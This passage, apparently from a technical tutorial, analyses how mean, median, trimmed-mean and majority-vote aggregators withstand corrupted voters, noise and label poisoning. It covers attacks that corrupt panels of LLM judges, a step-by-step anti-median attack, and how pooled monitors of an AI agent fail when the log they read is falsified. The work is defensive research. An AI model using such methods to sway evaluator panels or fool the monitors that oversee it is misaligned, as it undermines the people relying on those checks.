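The same algebra works for the mean if $p$ is replaced by the average honest score for the correct class, provided that the always-wrong voters report 0 on a positive input. In a large ensemble whose scores are spread like profile A's, randomly placed always-wrong voters overturn the mean when they make up 25% of the ensemble, and the vote when they make up 36%. With scores like profile B's, the thresholds are 29% for the mean and 10% for the vote. The vote is safer when the honest voters' accuracy is higher than their average score for the correct class, and the mean is safer when it is lower.

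### Owning random voters or picking the useful ones

The last two formulas for the vote correspond to two attack models that Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026) describe for panels of evaluators, such as LLM judges, in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*. In the *fixed-share* model, the attacker owns a fraction $\alpha$ of a large network from which the panel is drawn at random. Each sampled evaluator is malicious with probability $\alpha$, and malicious evaluators vote against the honest decision. In the *targeted* model, the attacker can replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the votes and picks only votes that support the honest decision.

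Lago and colleagues state their results in terms of *clarity* $\gamma$, the distance between the share of honest evaluators who vote yes and the threshold. With $p = 1/2 + \gamma$, the attacker wins half of the time at $\alpha = 1 - 1/(2p)$ in the fixed-share model and at $\alpha = p - 1/2$ in the targeted model. These are the formulas above, except that $p$ is here the share of honest evaluators who support the majority view on one particular case, and that view may be wrong. They ask whether a panel reproduces the decision of the whole population, and treat whether that decision is true as a separate question.

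A finite panel needs somewhat more agreement among its honest evaluators than an infinite one, to allow for chance variation in the votes. Suppose the attacker controls 10% of the evaluators and should succeed at most 1% of the time. In a panel of nine, about 92% of honest evaluators must agree under the fixed-share model and 93% under the targeted one, compared with 83% if there were no attacker. With 1,537 evaluators, the largest panel that Lago and colleagues plot, the requirements drop to about 59% and 63%.

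Adding evaluators helps only when the malicious fraction is below the critical value; above it, a larger panel is more likely to reach the attacker's decision. If honest evaluators support the honest decision with probability 0.8 and 40% of the network is malicious, the expected share of votes for that decision is 0.48. A panel of nine then reaches it about 45% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about 10%.

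Their pilot study gives some idea of how often this matters. They collected 40 yes-or-no verdicts from LLM evaluators on each of 50 cases, then calculated how often a random panel of seven would reach a different verdict from the full 40. For 47 cases this happened at most 1% of the time. When they let an attacker flip the two most useful of the 40 verdicts before the draw, 46 cases still met that standard, and 44 did after four flips. In most cases, the verdicts were lopsided enough that a targeted attack on 10% of them made little difference. However, the cases were hand-picked, so these counts don't show how often verdicts would be that lopsided in a real workload.

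Both models assume a weaker attacker than the threat model for the spam filters does, because the attacker must corrupt voters before the panel is drawn. An attacker who sees the panel first can direct every corruption at voters who are on it.

### When honest voters make the same mistakes

The derivation above assumes that voters err independently, but real classifiers often don't. They share training data and architectures, and some inputs are hard for all of them. Lago and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that the nine judges in one LLM panel were equivalent to about two independent votes.

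Suppose every filter in an ensemble is always right on half of the emails, and on the other, harder half is right with probability 0.6, independently given the email. Each filter then has accuracy 0.8. A very large honest ensemble still classifies every email correctly, because about 60% of the votes on the hard emails are correct. But if 20% of the filters are replaced by always-wrong ones, the share of correct votes on the hard emails falls to $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, and the majority is wrong on half of all emails. The formula with $p = 0.8$ gives a limit of 37.5%, but the true limits on the hard emails are 16.7% for always-wrong filters in random places and 10% for an attacker who replaces only correct votes.

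The step that used the law of large numbers fails because the share of correct votes settles at 1 or 0.6, depending on the email, rather than at 0.8. In this example the errors of any two voters have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.25. By the usual variance formula for equally correlated votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, nine voters are equivalent to three independent ones, and an ensemble of any size is equivalent to fewer than four.

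The limit of one half for blind inversion still holds here, since it doesn't depend on $p$ and the honest majority is right on both kinds of email. Correlation doesn't always help the attacker with the other attacks either. If the nine filters are copies of one model, together they are only as accurate as one filter, but whenever that model is right, all nine votes are correct and the attacker has to corrupt five of them. The limit therefore depends on how the correct votes are distributed over inputs, not just on average accuracy, which is why Lago and colleagues report the fraction of a workload that survives each level of corruption instead of one tolerable percentage.

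Correlation can make a majority vote less accurate than a single voter. Suppose that all nine filters are right on 64% of emails, and that on the other 36% exactly four are right, chosen at random for each email. Each filter is then right on $0.64 + 0.36 \times 4/9 = 80\%$ of emails, but the majority is right on only 64%.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) proves results about voters who report binary labels. The honest voters all have the same accuracy but can be correlated in any way. Up to $k$ adversaries know the truth and the honest reports and can collude, so always-wrong voters are a special case. Guo and Kong look for the aggregator with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is its extra error over an ideal aggregator that is given only the honest voters' reports and how those voters are correlated.

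If error is the absolute distance between the output and the truth, the best rule is the trimmed mean of the labels with that same $k$, as long as the adversaries' share stays below a bound that depends on how informative the voters are. With nine voters and $k=2$, the server outputs 1 for a vote of 7 to 2, just as it does for a unanimous 9 to 0, because two adversaries could have turned the second into the first. A vote of 5 to 4 gives 0.6.

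When the output has to be yes or no, the best rule drops the same labels and then follows one of the remaining voters at random, so a vote of 5 to 4 leads to a positive decision 60% of the time. This seems an odd way to filter email, though its appeal is easy to see in the example with the 36% of split emails. The rule is optimal only against the worst possible correlations. The worst-case regret depends on the fraction of adversaries, not their number, so adding voters in the same proportions gives no extra protection, although it would if the voters were independent.

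### Flipped labels in training, where the mean can win

Some of the most striking evidence for the plain mean comes from distributed training, in which a server and several *workers* build one model together. Each worker repeatedly computes from its own data how the model should change and sends the server a message, a long vector of numbers. The server aggregates the messages and updates the model. In a *label poisoning* attack, some workers have wrong labels in their data but otherwise follow the rules. The results don't transfer directly to voting ensembles, because the server is aggregating training messages, not votes.

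Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that the mean can beat rules designed to resist attacks. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of poisoned workers. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's average message and the honest average, and let $\xi$ be the largest such distance for an honest worker. The key step is an identity:

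$$\text{mean of all} - \text{mean of honest} = \delta\,(\text{mean of poisoned} - \text{mean of honest}).$$

The attack can therefore shift the mean by at most $\delta A$, and the error that remains after long training is of order $\delta^2 A^2$. For a robust rule, the corresponding error is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\rho$ (unrelated to the correlation above) measures how well the rule approximates the honest average. A robust rule can't separate poisoned messages from unusual honest ones, so its error grows with the disagreement among honest workers.

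When the workers' data differ a lot, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$. The error is then of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ for the mean and $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean's extra factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$ is about 1.6 when 10% of the workers are poisoned and 25 when 40% are. Peng and colleagues prove that no rule that treats workers alike can achieve an error of lower order than $\delta^2\xi^2$ in this case.

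The argument requires $A$ to be bounded, which it is when the attacker can only send wrong labels. Peng and colleagues prove the bound for softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, and measure it for neural networks. An attacker who can send any vector can make $A$ arbitrarily large, which leaves the mean with no protection.

In one set of experiments they trained a small neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten workers, one of them poisoned. The poisoned worker changed each digit $b$ to $9-b$ with some probability. FABA is a filter for outlying messages, and LFighter groups similar messages and discards the groups that look poisoned. These are some of the test accuracies:

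| Workers' data | Labels flipped by the poisoned worker | Mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Different | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Very different | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Very different | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

In the third row, nobody flipped a label, yet the trimmed mean did more than 14 percentage points worse than the mean because it discarded honest messages that happened to be unusual. If only one worker has many examples of the digit 7, its messages look like outliers.

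The paper's title slightly oversells the result. The mean beat the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations of data and flipping rate (in one by 0.01 points), but in the second row FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points. When Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on randomly divided data, the mean was visibly worse than the robust rules. The mean's advantage is clearest when honest workers differ enough to make outlier detection unreliable.

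Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the result to networks without a server, where each participant aggregates only its neighbours' models. The weighted mean's error depends on the poisoned fraction of the whole network, while the error of the best robust rules they analyse depends on the largest poisoned fraction in any neighbourhood. With one poisoned participant in ten, the first fraction is 10%, but the second can be a third. When the participants' data were similar, the robust rules again did as well as the weighted mean or better.

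*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker that sees the model in every round and chooses which labels to flip. For each example it controls, the attacker calculates which false label would push the update furthest from the honest direction. It then flips the labels of the examples where the push is greatest, up to its limit. Under the mean, flipping as few as 5% of the labels this way reduced accuracy or made training unstable, and did more damage than the same number of random flips. The attack also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

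With the same budget, an attacker can do more harm by controlling more examples and flipping a smaller share of them, presumably because it has more examples to choose from. An attacker on an ensemble likewise gains by choosing which correct votes to replace. These results are consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which compares the mean with other rules but does not guarantee that the mean's error is small.

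### What carries over to votes

The identity for the mean holds for scores as well as for training messages, with $\delta = f/n$. Peng and colleagues had to prove a bound on $A$ for wrong labels, but here the bound holds for every kind of false score because scores are confined to $[0,1]$. Unlike training, voting applies a threshold of 0.5, so the shift still has to be compared with the margin.

Discarding unusual honest reports has the same drawback here. Suppose only three of the nine filters detect a new trick and report 0.95, while the other six report 0.40. Without any attacker, the median is 0.40 and the majority vote is 3 to 6, so both let the spam through. The mean is 0.583 and blocks it, but only narrowly. Inverting one of the three high reports lowers the mean to 0.483, and the spam gets through.

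## Gaussian noise added to the scores

A score inversion always carries a report to the other side of 0.5. Random noise has no preferred direction and raises a score as often as it lowers it. In a *Gaussian score noise* attack, corrupted voter $i$ reports

$$s_i = h_i + z_i, \qquad z_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $z_i$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. About two thirds of the draws lie between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Each corrupted voter makes a new, independent draw for every email. The attacker doesn't have to know the true label, the other scores or the aggregator. There may be no attacker at all, since a faulty chip or a poor radio link can do the same thing to a score.

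The noisy score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A real server would reject such a report or *clip* it, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The first calculations leave out clipping so that its effect is easy to see when it is added.

### One noisy score in each aggregator

Suppose that only the filter at 0.62 in profile A is noisy. These are the results for five possible draws:

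| Draw | Reported score | Mean | Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | Median | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.666 | 0.684 | 0.68 | 7 to 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.654 | 0.664 | 0.68 | 7 to 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.68 | 6 to 3 |
| −5 | −4.38 | 0.110 | 0.650 | 0.68 | 6 to 3 |
| +5 | 5.62 | 1.221 | 0.730 | 0.74 | 7 to 2 |

The mean moves by one ninth of the draw, however large. The trimmed mean is more sensitive to small draws because it divides by five instead of nine, but it stops moving once the noisy score drops below 0.45 or rises above 0.85. The median stays between 0.68 and 0.74, the two middle scores of the other eight filters. The geometric median is the same as the median here, and a weighted vote on scores moves by $w_i z_i$. The majority vote changes by one vote only when the draw is below −0.12.

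With $f$ noisy voters, the independent draws partly cancel. Their sum has variance $f\sigma^2$, so the mean has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{f}}{n}.$$

If the honest mean is above 0.5, the probability that noise changes the decision is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{n \times \text{margin}}{\sigma\sqrt{f}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The scores of the noisy voters don't appear in this formula, so it makes no difference to the mean which $f$ voters are noisy.

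It makes a large difference to the vote. A voter whose score is a distance $d$ from the threshold changes its vote with probability

$$\Phi(-d/\sigma).$$

At $\sigma = 0.3$, the probability that noise flips a vote is 8% for the filter with a score of 0.92, 21% for the one at 0.74 and 39% for the one at 0.58. Thresholding therefore turns noise into random flips, as in the error model of Shicht and Cassuto, except that each voter has its own flip probability. That probability never reaches one half, because even enormous noise only makes a vote nearly random.

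If every voter flipped at the same rate below one half, a large ensemble would keep its majority decision, but with unequal rates it may not. Suppose that 60% of a very large ensemble scores a spam email 0.51 and the other 40% scores it 0.05. Without noise, the majority vote is correct. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on every voter, the voters at 0.51 are correct only 54% of the time, while those at 0.05 almost never change their votes. The share of correct votes falls to about 32%. Adding the noise to a random 37% of the voters is enough to lose the correct majority.

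### Small noise favours the mean, large noise the median

Now suppose that three filters in profile A are noisy, the ones at 0.68, 0.62 and 0.58. The other six filters give four positive votes and two negative ones, so the vote fails only if all three noisy filters vote negative. Their distances from the threshold are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08, which makes the probability of failure

$$\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{0.18}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{0.12}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{0.08}{\sigma}\right).$$

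At $\sigma = 0.3$ the three factors are 0.274, 0.345 and 0.395, and their product is 0.037. The median fails in exactly the same cases.

The mean fails when the three noise draws sum to −1.49 or less. At $\sigma = 0.3$, that sum has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{3} = 0.52$, so it has to be at least 2.87 standard deviations below zero.

The trimmed mean with $k=2$ fails exactly when all three noisy scores are at most 0.16. In that case it averages the highest of the three with the honest scores 0.35, 0.45, 0.74 and 0.80. These four sum to 2.34, and the five scores must sum to 2.5 to average 0.5. The probability of failure is therefore the same kind of product, with distances of 0.52, 0.46 and 0.42.

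| $\sigma$ | Mean | Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | Median and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 7.6% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 19% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 39% | 8.4% | 11% |
| No limit | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The mean and the median fail equally often, 7% of the time, at about $\sigma = 0.59$. When the noise is small, the vote does worse because thresholding discards the confidence of the other filters. A draw of −0.08 flips the vote of the filter at 0.58 but lowers the mean by less than 0.01. When the noise is large, thresholding protects the vote. A draw of −10 flips only one vote, as a draw of −1 does, but it alone lowers the mean below zero. The vote fails only if three draws are bad at once, which happens one time in eight when each draw is equally likely to be good or bad.

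This ceiling depends on how many spare votes the honest majority has. If only two filters in profile A are noisy, no amount of noise can change the vote, because the attacker needs three flips. If four positive filters are noisy, at least three of them must flip, so the ceiling is 5/16, or 31%. For the mean, the ceiling is 50% even with a single noisy filter, and one filter with $\sigma = 3$ overturns the decision 31% of the time.

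Profile B has no spare votes, so it has no crossover. If one of the filters at 0.95 is noisy, the median fails with probability $\Phi(-0.45/\sigma)$ and the mean with probability $\Phi(-1.85/\sigma)$. The mean's failure probability is lower for every $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the median fails 6.7% of the time and the mean practically never.

The mean's advantage at small noise levels also depends on which voters are noisy. If they are the three most confident filters in profile A (0.92, 0.85 and 0.80), the mean still fails 0.21% of the time at $\sigma = 0.3$, but the median's failure rate drops from 3.7% to 0.16%. Noise damages the vote most when it is added to the scores of undecided voters, unlike score inversion, which damages the mean most when the voter is confident.

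### What clipping changes

Clipping changes only the mean's column in the table. It never moves a score across 0.5, so it doesn't affect the vote or the thresholded median. It doesn't affect the trimmed mean's decisions in this example either, because a score at or below 0.16 stays at or below 0.16 after clipping.

Clipping limits the harm any one voter can do. With clipping, a noise draw of −5 on the filter at 0.62 produces a report of 0, which lowers the mean by 0.069 instead of 0.556. The six honest filters in profile A sum to 4.11, so the clipped mean fails only if the three clipped noisy scores sum to 0.39 or less. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the failure rate falls from 0.2% to about 0.09%, and at $\sigma = 3$ it falls from 39% to about 10%. Very large noise turns each noisy report into a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The mean then fails only when all three are 0, so its failure rate has the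 same 12.5% ceiling as the vote's.

Clipping the scores removes the crossover. If three clipped scores sum to at most 0.39, each is below 0.5, so all three votes have flipped. Every set of draws that defeats the clipped mean therefore also defeats the median, while some sets defeat only the median. Much of the median's apparent advantage under heavy noise comes from allowing scores outside the valid range.

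Clipping has a cost, which is bias. A filter at 0.95 has very little room above it and a lot below, so clipping removes most of the upward draws and keeps most of the downward ones. Its average report is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{clipped score}] = \int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\frac{h-t}{\sigma}\right)dt,$$

which comes to 0.85 at $\sigma = 0.3$, 0.67 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.56 at $\sigma = 3$. A filter at 0.62 hardly changes at $\sigma = 0.3$ (its average is 0.61), and one at 0.50 doesn't change at all. Confident scores thus lose the most.

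Adding voters reduces the random scatter but not the bias from clipping. Suppose a noisy network connects every voter of a very large ensemble to the server, and 40% of the voters score a spam email 0.95 while 60% score it 0.22. Without noise, the mean score is 0.512 and the ensemble correctly classifies the email as spam. With clipped noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, the average reports are 0.854 and 0.260, so the mean falls to 0.498 and the ensemble misses the spam. If the noisy scores weren't clipped, the noise would average out and the mean would be 0.512.

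A server can also reduce the scatter by asking a voter the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. Sadig and colleagues reject noise on a network's raw outputs as a defence because somebody who queries the network many times can average the noise away. The average of 100 unclipped reports with $\sigma = 3$ has the same noise as one report with $\sigma = 0.3$, so in profile A the mean's failure rate falls from 39% to 0.2%. If the reports are clipped, the average settles at the biased value, which is still on the correct side of 0.5. An attacker can defeat the method by drawing the noise once per email and reusing it each time the server asks about that email.

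### When every voter is a little noisy

So far the honest scores were fixed numbers and only a few voters were noisy. Much of statistics starts from a different situation, in which every report equals one correct value plus an independent Gaussian error of the same size. The mean is the better estimator there. For a large number of reports the variances are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{median}) \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

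The factor $\pi/2$, about 1.57, comes from the formula for the variance of a sample median, approximately $1/(4n\,g^2)$, where $g$ is the height of the error distribution at its centre. A normal distribution has $g = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the variance is about $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$. The median of 100 reports is therefore about as precise as the mean of 64.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare the median and the mean as ways to pool readings from software monitors that watch an AI agent. In their simulation, the median's variance was 1.55 times the mean's. A detector that uses the median needs about $\pi/2$ times as many readings to detect a violation, since each pooled reading carries less information. They describe this as the tradeoff for tolerating monitors that report false values.

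The penalty is slightly smaller for nine voters, a factor of about 1.49. To see its effect on decisions, suppose that the correct score for an email is 0.6 and that each of nine filters reports it with an error of standard deviation 0.3. The mean falls below 0.5 with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. Each filter votes correctly with probability $\Phi(1/3) = 0.63$, so the median's error rate without an attack is 20.6%, the chance that at most four of the nine filters vote correctly.

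The factor of $\pi/2$ applies only to Gaussian errors. With heavier-tailed errors, in which extreme values are more common, the median can have a lower variance than the mean. For Laplace errors, its variance is half the mean's in large samples. The median can also be off-centre, and a comparison of variances then leaves out the main error. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) finds that median-like rules for distributed training need the distribution of honest messages to have a single, concentrated peak, and that they can otherwise fail even without an attacker. In one experiment on an unbalanced set of handwritten digits, models trained with such rules learned the two common classes and ignored the other eight. Profile B, with one group at 0.95 and another at 0.40, isn't single-peaked either.

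### Choosing weights for noisy voters

A server that knows how noisy each connection is can do better than a plain mean. Ben-Hur, Goren and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Noise in Ensemble Classification with Real-Valued Base Functions*, study an ensemble whose members send confidence values over noisy channels. The values can be any real numbers, and the decision is the sign of their sum, so subtracting 0.5 from every spam score gives the same set-up. Let $c_i = h_i - 0.5$ be the result and $\sigma_i$ the noise on channel $i$. The probability that noise changes the decision is

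$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\left|\sum_i c_i\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}\right).$$

This generalises the formula for $f$ equally noisy voters. Only the total variance matters, so moving variance from one voter to another doesn't improve an unweighted sum. Three filters with $\sigma = 0.3$ do as much harm to the mean as one with $\sigma = 0.52$. These cases affect the vote in profile A very differently, because a single noisy filter can't overturn it.

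Weights $w_i$ change the formula. If the honest sum is positive, the probability becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2}}\right).$$

For a single input, the best weights are proportional to $c_i/\sigma_i^2$, which favours confident voters with little noise. Suppose two filters score an email 0.90 and 0.55, each with $\sigma = 0.3$. Noise changes the decision 14.4% of the time with equal weights, and 9.0% of the time with weights in the ratio 0.40 to 0.05.

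The server can't use these ideal weights because they depend on honest scores that it never receives, and they differ from one email to the next. Ben-Hur and colleagues instead look for one set of weights that minimises the average probability, over a training set, that noise changes the ensemble's decision. They do this by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers this average. The method needs the trained classifiers, some inputs and the variances of the noise, but no correct labels or noise samples. Its goal is to reproduce the noiseless ensemble's decisions, including its mistakes. The total error rate is at most the noiseless error rate plus the probability that noise changes the decision.

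The experiments used three medical datasets, with 195 to 569 cases each, and ensembles of 30 to 60 very simple decision rules. Each ensemble was retrained on 500 random selections of the data and tested on the remaining fifth. The optimised weights beat equal weights across the range of noise levels, typically by about 5 decibels, so the ensemble tolerated roughly three times as much noise variance at the same error rate. The gap closed at the extremes, where the noise was either negligible or so strong that both methods did no better than chance. All channels were equally noisy, so the gain must have come from giving more weight to members whose confidence values stood out from the noise. The journal version, *Ensemble Classification With Noisy Real-Valued Base Functions* (Ben-Hur, Goren and colleagues, 2023), also optimises how strongly each member amplifies its signal before sending it.

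*Robust Regression with Ensembles Communicating over Noisy Channels* (Ben-Hur and Cassuto, 2024) extends the approach to ensembles that predict a number. In its opening example, five decision trees estimate a wavy curve, and one channel has 20 times the noise variance of each of the others. The average of the five is visibly worse than it would be without noise. There is no threshold to absorb small errors, so every noise draw affects the output. Ben-Hur and Cassuto also test gradient boosting, a method in which each new member corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Larger ensembles had larger errors when training ignored the noise, because each additional member added more of it, but smaller errors when training took the noise into account.

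All three papers assume that the server knows the noise variances in advance, which is reasonable for a chip or a radio link that engineers can measure. But if an attacker picks different voters for each email, the server's weights will be set for the wrong voters.

### Independent noise and coordinated flips

Experiments on distributed training directly compare noise with flips, although they aggregate model updates instead of votes. Gaussian attacks are a common easy test in this literature. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) replaced 6 of 20 training messages with random vectors whose entries had a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed, while the geometric median performed as if there were no attack. The attack did little to distinguish the robust rules from each other. Even a rule with no guarantee against false messages remained effective, which the paper attributes to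 the weakness of the attack.

Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, simulated 20 hospitals that jointly train a classifier for images of colon tissue. Four of them were malicious. In the noise attack, each of the four added independent Gaussian noise to every number in its update. In the flip attack, each reversed the sign of every number. These are the final accuracies when the hospitals had different mixes of cases:

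| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.6% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Noise | 74.7% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| Sign flips | 67.9% | 67.7% | 68.2% |

Each rule lost between 1.5 and 3 percentage points under noise and between 8 and 10 under label flips. The noise was too weak to give the median an advantage over the mean, which fits the left side of the crossover in profile A.

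Abed and colleagues' defence filters updates before averaging them. Several hospitals check each update against the median of the other updates they hold. They reject it if its size is far from the median size in at least two of the network's four layers, or if it points against the median direction. Hospitals whose updates keep failing these checks lose influence and can be temporarily suspended.

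When the number of malicious hospitals rose from 4 to 11 of the 20, accuracy under noise fell only from 77.2% to 73.1%, even though 11 is a majority. Under flips, accuracy was still 77.6% with 8 malicious hospitals but fell to 13.2% with 10, and the filter rejected 96% of the honest updates. Abed and colleagues explain that independent noise gives the attackers no common direction, so they can't shift the median together. Reversed updates all point the same way, so once they are the majority of the updates that a checker holds, the median points that way too and honest updates look like the outliers.

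This explanation is sound, but the attacks also differ in how they affect the size of an update. Added noise makes an update larger, so the size check catches it. Reversing the signs leaves the size unchanged, so only the direction check can detect it. The filter also excludes rejected hospitals from later comparisons, which keeps noisy updates from becoming a majority of the reference set. The median alone failed when most hospitals were noisy.

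Profile A allows a cleaner comparison, because the same three filters can have the same amount of noise with or without independence. Suppose that the filters at 0.68, 0.62 and 0.58 all add the same draw, perhaps because they share a faulty connection. Without clipping, the failure rates are:

| | Mean | Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | Median and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.3$, independent draws | 0.2% | 0.02% | 3.7% |
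| $\sigma = 0.3$, one shared draw | 4.9% | 4.2% | 27% |
| $\sigma = 3$, independent draws | 39% | 8.4% | 11% |
| $\sigma = 3$, one shared draw | 43% | 43% | 48% |

The median's failure rate at $\sigma = 3$ has more than quadrupled, although no individual report has become noisier. The median used to fail only after three separate bad draws, and now one is enough. The ceiling on the failure rate rises from 12.5% to 50% for both the median and the trimmed mean. Because the draw is random, it pushes all three filters in the helpful direction half of the time, whereas attackers who coordinate deliberately can choose the harmful direction every time. Acharya and colleagues observe a related difference in panels of three LLM judges, where symmetric corruption tends to average out and biased corruption does not.

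Adding voters doesn't help much against shared noise or correlated mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same activity log. If somebody falsifies the log, all five will be wrong, and so will a sixth monitor that reads it.

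## Anti-median attacks: voters that report against the consensus

Attackers must know which direction is harmful to coordinate false reports in that direction. In an *anti-median attack*, the corrupted voters work out which side of the threshold the honest voters' median score is on, and all report a score on the other side.

"Anti-median attack" is a descriptive name, not a standard one, although related attacks have their own names, such as the Strongest Inverted Attack that Dhasade and colleagues test. The established term is *anti-median function*, which comes from location theory and is unrelated to attacks. *Axioms for consensus functions on the n-cube* (Garcia-Martinez, McMorris and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the point with the largest total distance to all the voters, a sensible place for something nobody wants nearby. For yes-or-no votes, this is the minority answer. For scores,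 it can be on the same side of 0.5 as the median. If three filters score an email 0.95 and six score it 0.40, the median is 0.40, so an anti-median attack would report a score above 0.5. But the point between 0 and 1 with the largest total distance to the nine scores is 0.

### The attack step by step

For each email, an attacker who controls $f$ voters does the following:

1. Observe the honest scores, or estimate their median from the scores that the corrupted voters' own classifiers computed.
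2. If the median is above 0.5, aim low. If it is below, aim high.
3. Choose a value $v$ on that side.
4. Make all $f$ voters report $v$.

Unlike an always-wrong voter, this attacker doesn't need to know the correct label, but the attack helps the ensemble whenever the honest median is wrong. Suppose the email with three scores of 0.95 and six of 0.40 is spam. If two of the filters at 0.40 report 0.51 instead, the vote changes from 3–6 to 5–4 and the server correctly blocks the email.

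The estimate in the first step can be crude, because only the side matters. Suppose the attacker controls three of the nine filters, chosen at random, and uses the median of their three scores as the estimate. In profile A, this estimate is on the wrong side for the 7 of 84 possible triples that include both doubtful filters. These errors don't prevent any successful attacks, because the attacker needs three positive filters to overturn the vote, and three positive filters always give the correct side.

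In profile B, by contrast, an attacker who knows the honest median can overturn the vote with 80 of the 84 triples, since one confident filter is enough. An attacker who has to estimate the median succeeds with only 50. With the other 34, the estimate is on the wrong side, so the false reports add votes to the correct majority.

### Three values to report

The attacker still has to choose $v$. One option is the mirror image of the median, $1 - 0.68 = 0.32$ in profile A. Another is the extreme, 0. The third is a value just across the threshold, such as 0.49. These are the results when the filters at 0.68, 0.62 and 0.58 all report the chosen value:

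| Reported value | Mean | Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | Median | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 0.468 | 0.45 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.32 | 0.563 | 0.532 | 0.45 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.49 | 0.620 | 0.602 | 0.49 | 4 to 5 |

All three values overturn the median and the vote, but only 0 overturns the mean. A false report of 0.49 is inconspicuous because it indicates that the filter is almost undecided, and it is closer to the honest mean of 0.666 than four of the nine honest scores are. The vote still counts it as a full vote against.

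A report just below 0.5 affects the mean's decision in almost the same way as removing the voter. The mean then fails only if the uncorrupted scores already average about 0.5 or less. The difference is clear from the number of voters that an attacker needs when free to choose which ones to corrupt:

| Reported value | A: mean | A: trimmed, $k=2$ | A: median | B: mean | B: trimmed, $k=2$ | B: median |
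|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mirror image | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The attacker can corrupt at most four of the nine voters, so it cannot reach the entries of 5. With four reports of 0.49, the mean stays above the threshold in both profiles, though in profile B it is only 0.501. A single report of 0.49 overturns the median in profile B but leaves the mean at 0.654.

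Schroth and colleagues build a general attack from the same observation. For each aggregator, they plot how far a false report moves the output against the value reported, which gives a *sensitivity curve*. The attacker then reports the smallest value that has the largest effect. The mean has no such value, because a larger false value always moves it further. The median depends mainly on the number of false values and hardly on their size.

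### How far a minority can push the median

A corrupted minority can't push the median outside the range of the honest scores. Let $n = 2m+1$ be the number of voters and $f \le m$ the number corrupted. At least $m+1$ reports are at or below the median, and at most $m$ of those are false, so at least one is honest. The median is therefore no lower than the lowest honest score. By the same argument, at least $m+1$ reports are at or above the median, so it is no higher than the highest honest score.

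A sharper version gives the exact limits. Write $g_{(1)} \le \dots \le g_{(n-f)}$ for the scores of the uncorrupted voters. If all $f$ false reports are very low, they take up the $f$ lowest places, so the median is $g_{(m+1-f)}$. If they are all very high, the median is $g_{(m+1)}$. If they all equal some $v$ between these two scores, then at least $m+1$ reports are at or below $v$ and at least $m+1$ are at or above it, which makes $v$ itself the median. The attacker can therefore set the median to any value in the interval

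$$\big[\,g_{(m+1-f)},\; g_{(m+1)}\,\big]$$

and to nothing outside it. With the filters at 0.68, 0.62 and 0.58 corrupted, the interval in profile A runs from 0.45 to 0.85. The attacker can choose any score in it, which matters when the server uses the score as well as the decision.

The honest-range guarantee protects the decision when all the uncorrupted scores are on the same side of 0.5. Otherwise the decision is safe only if the whole interval is on one side, and in profile A it crosses 0.5.

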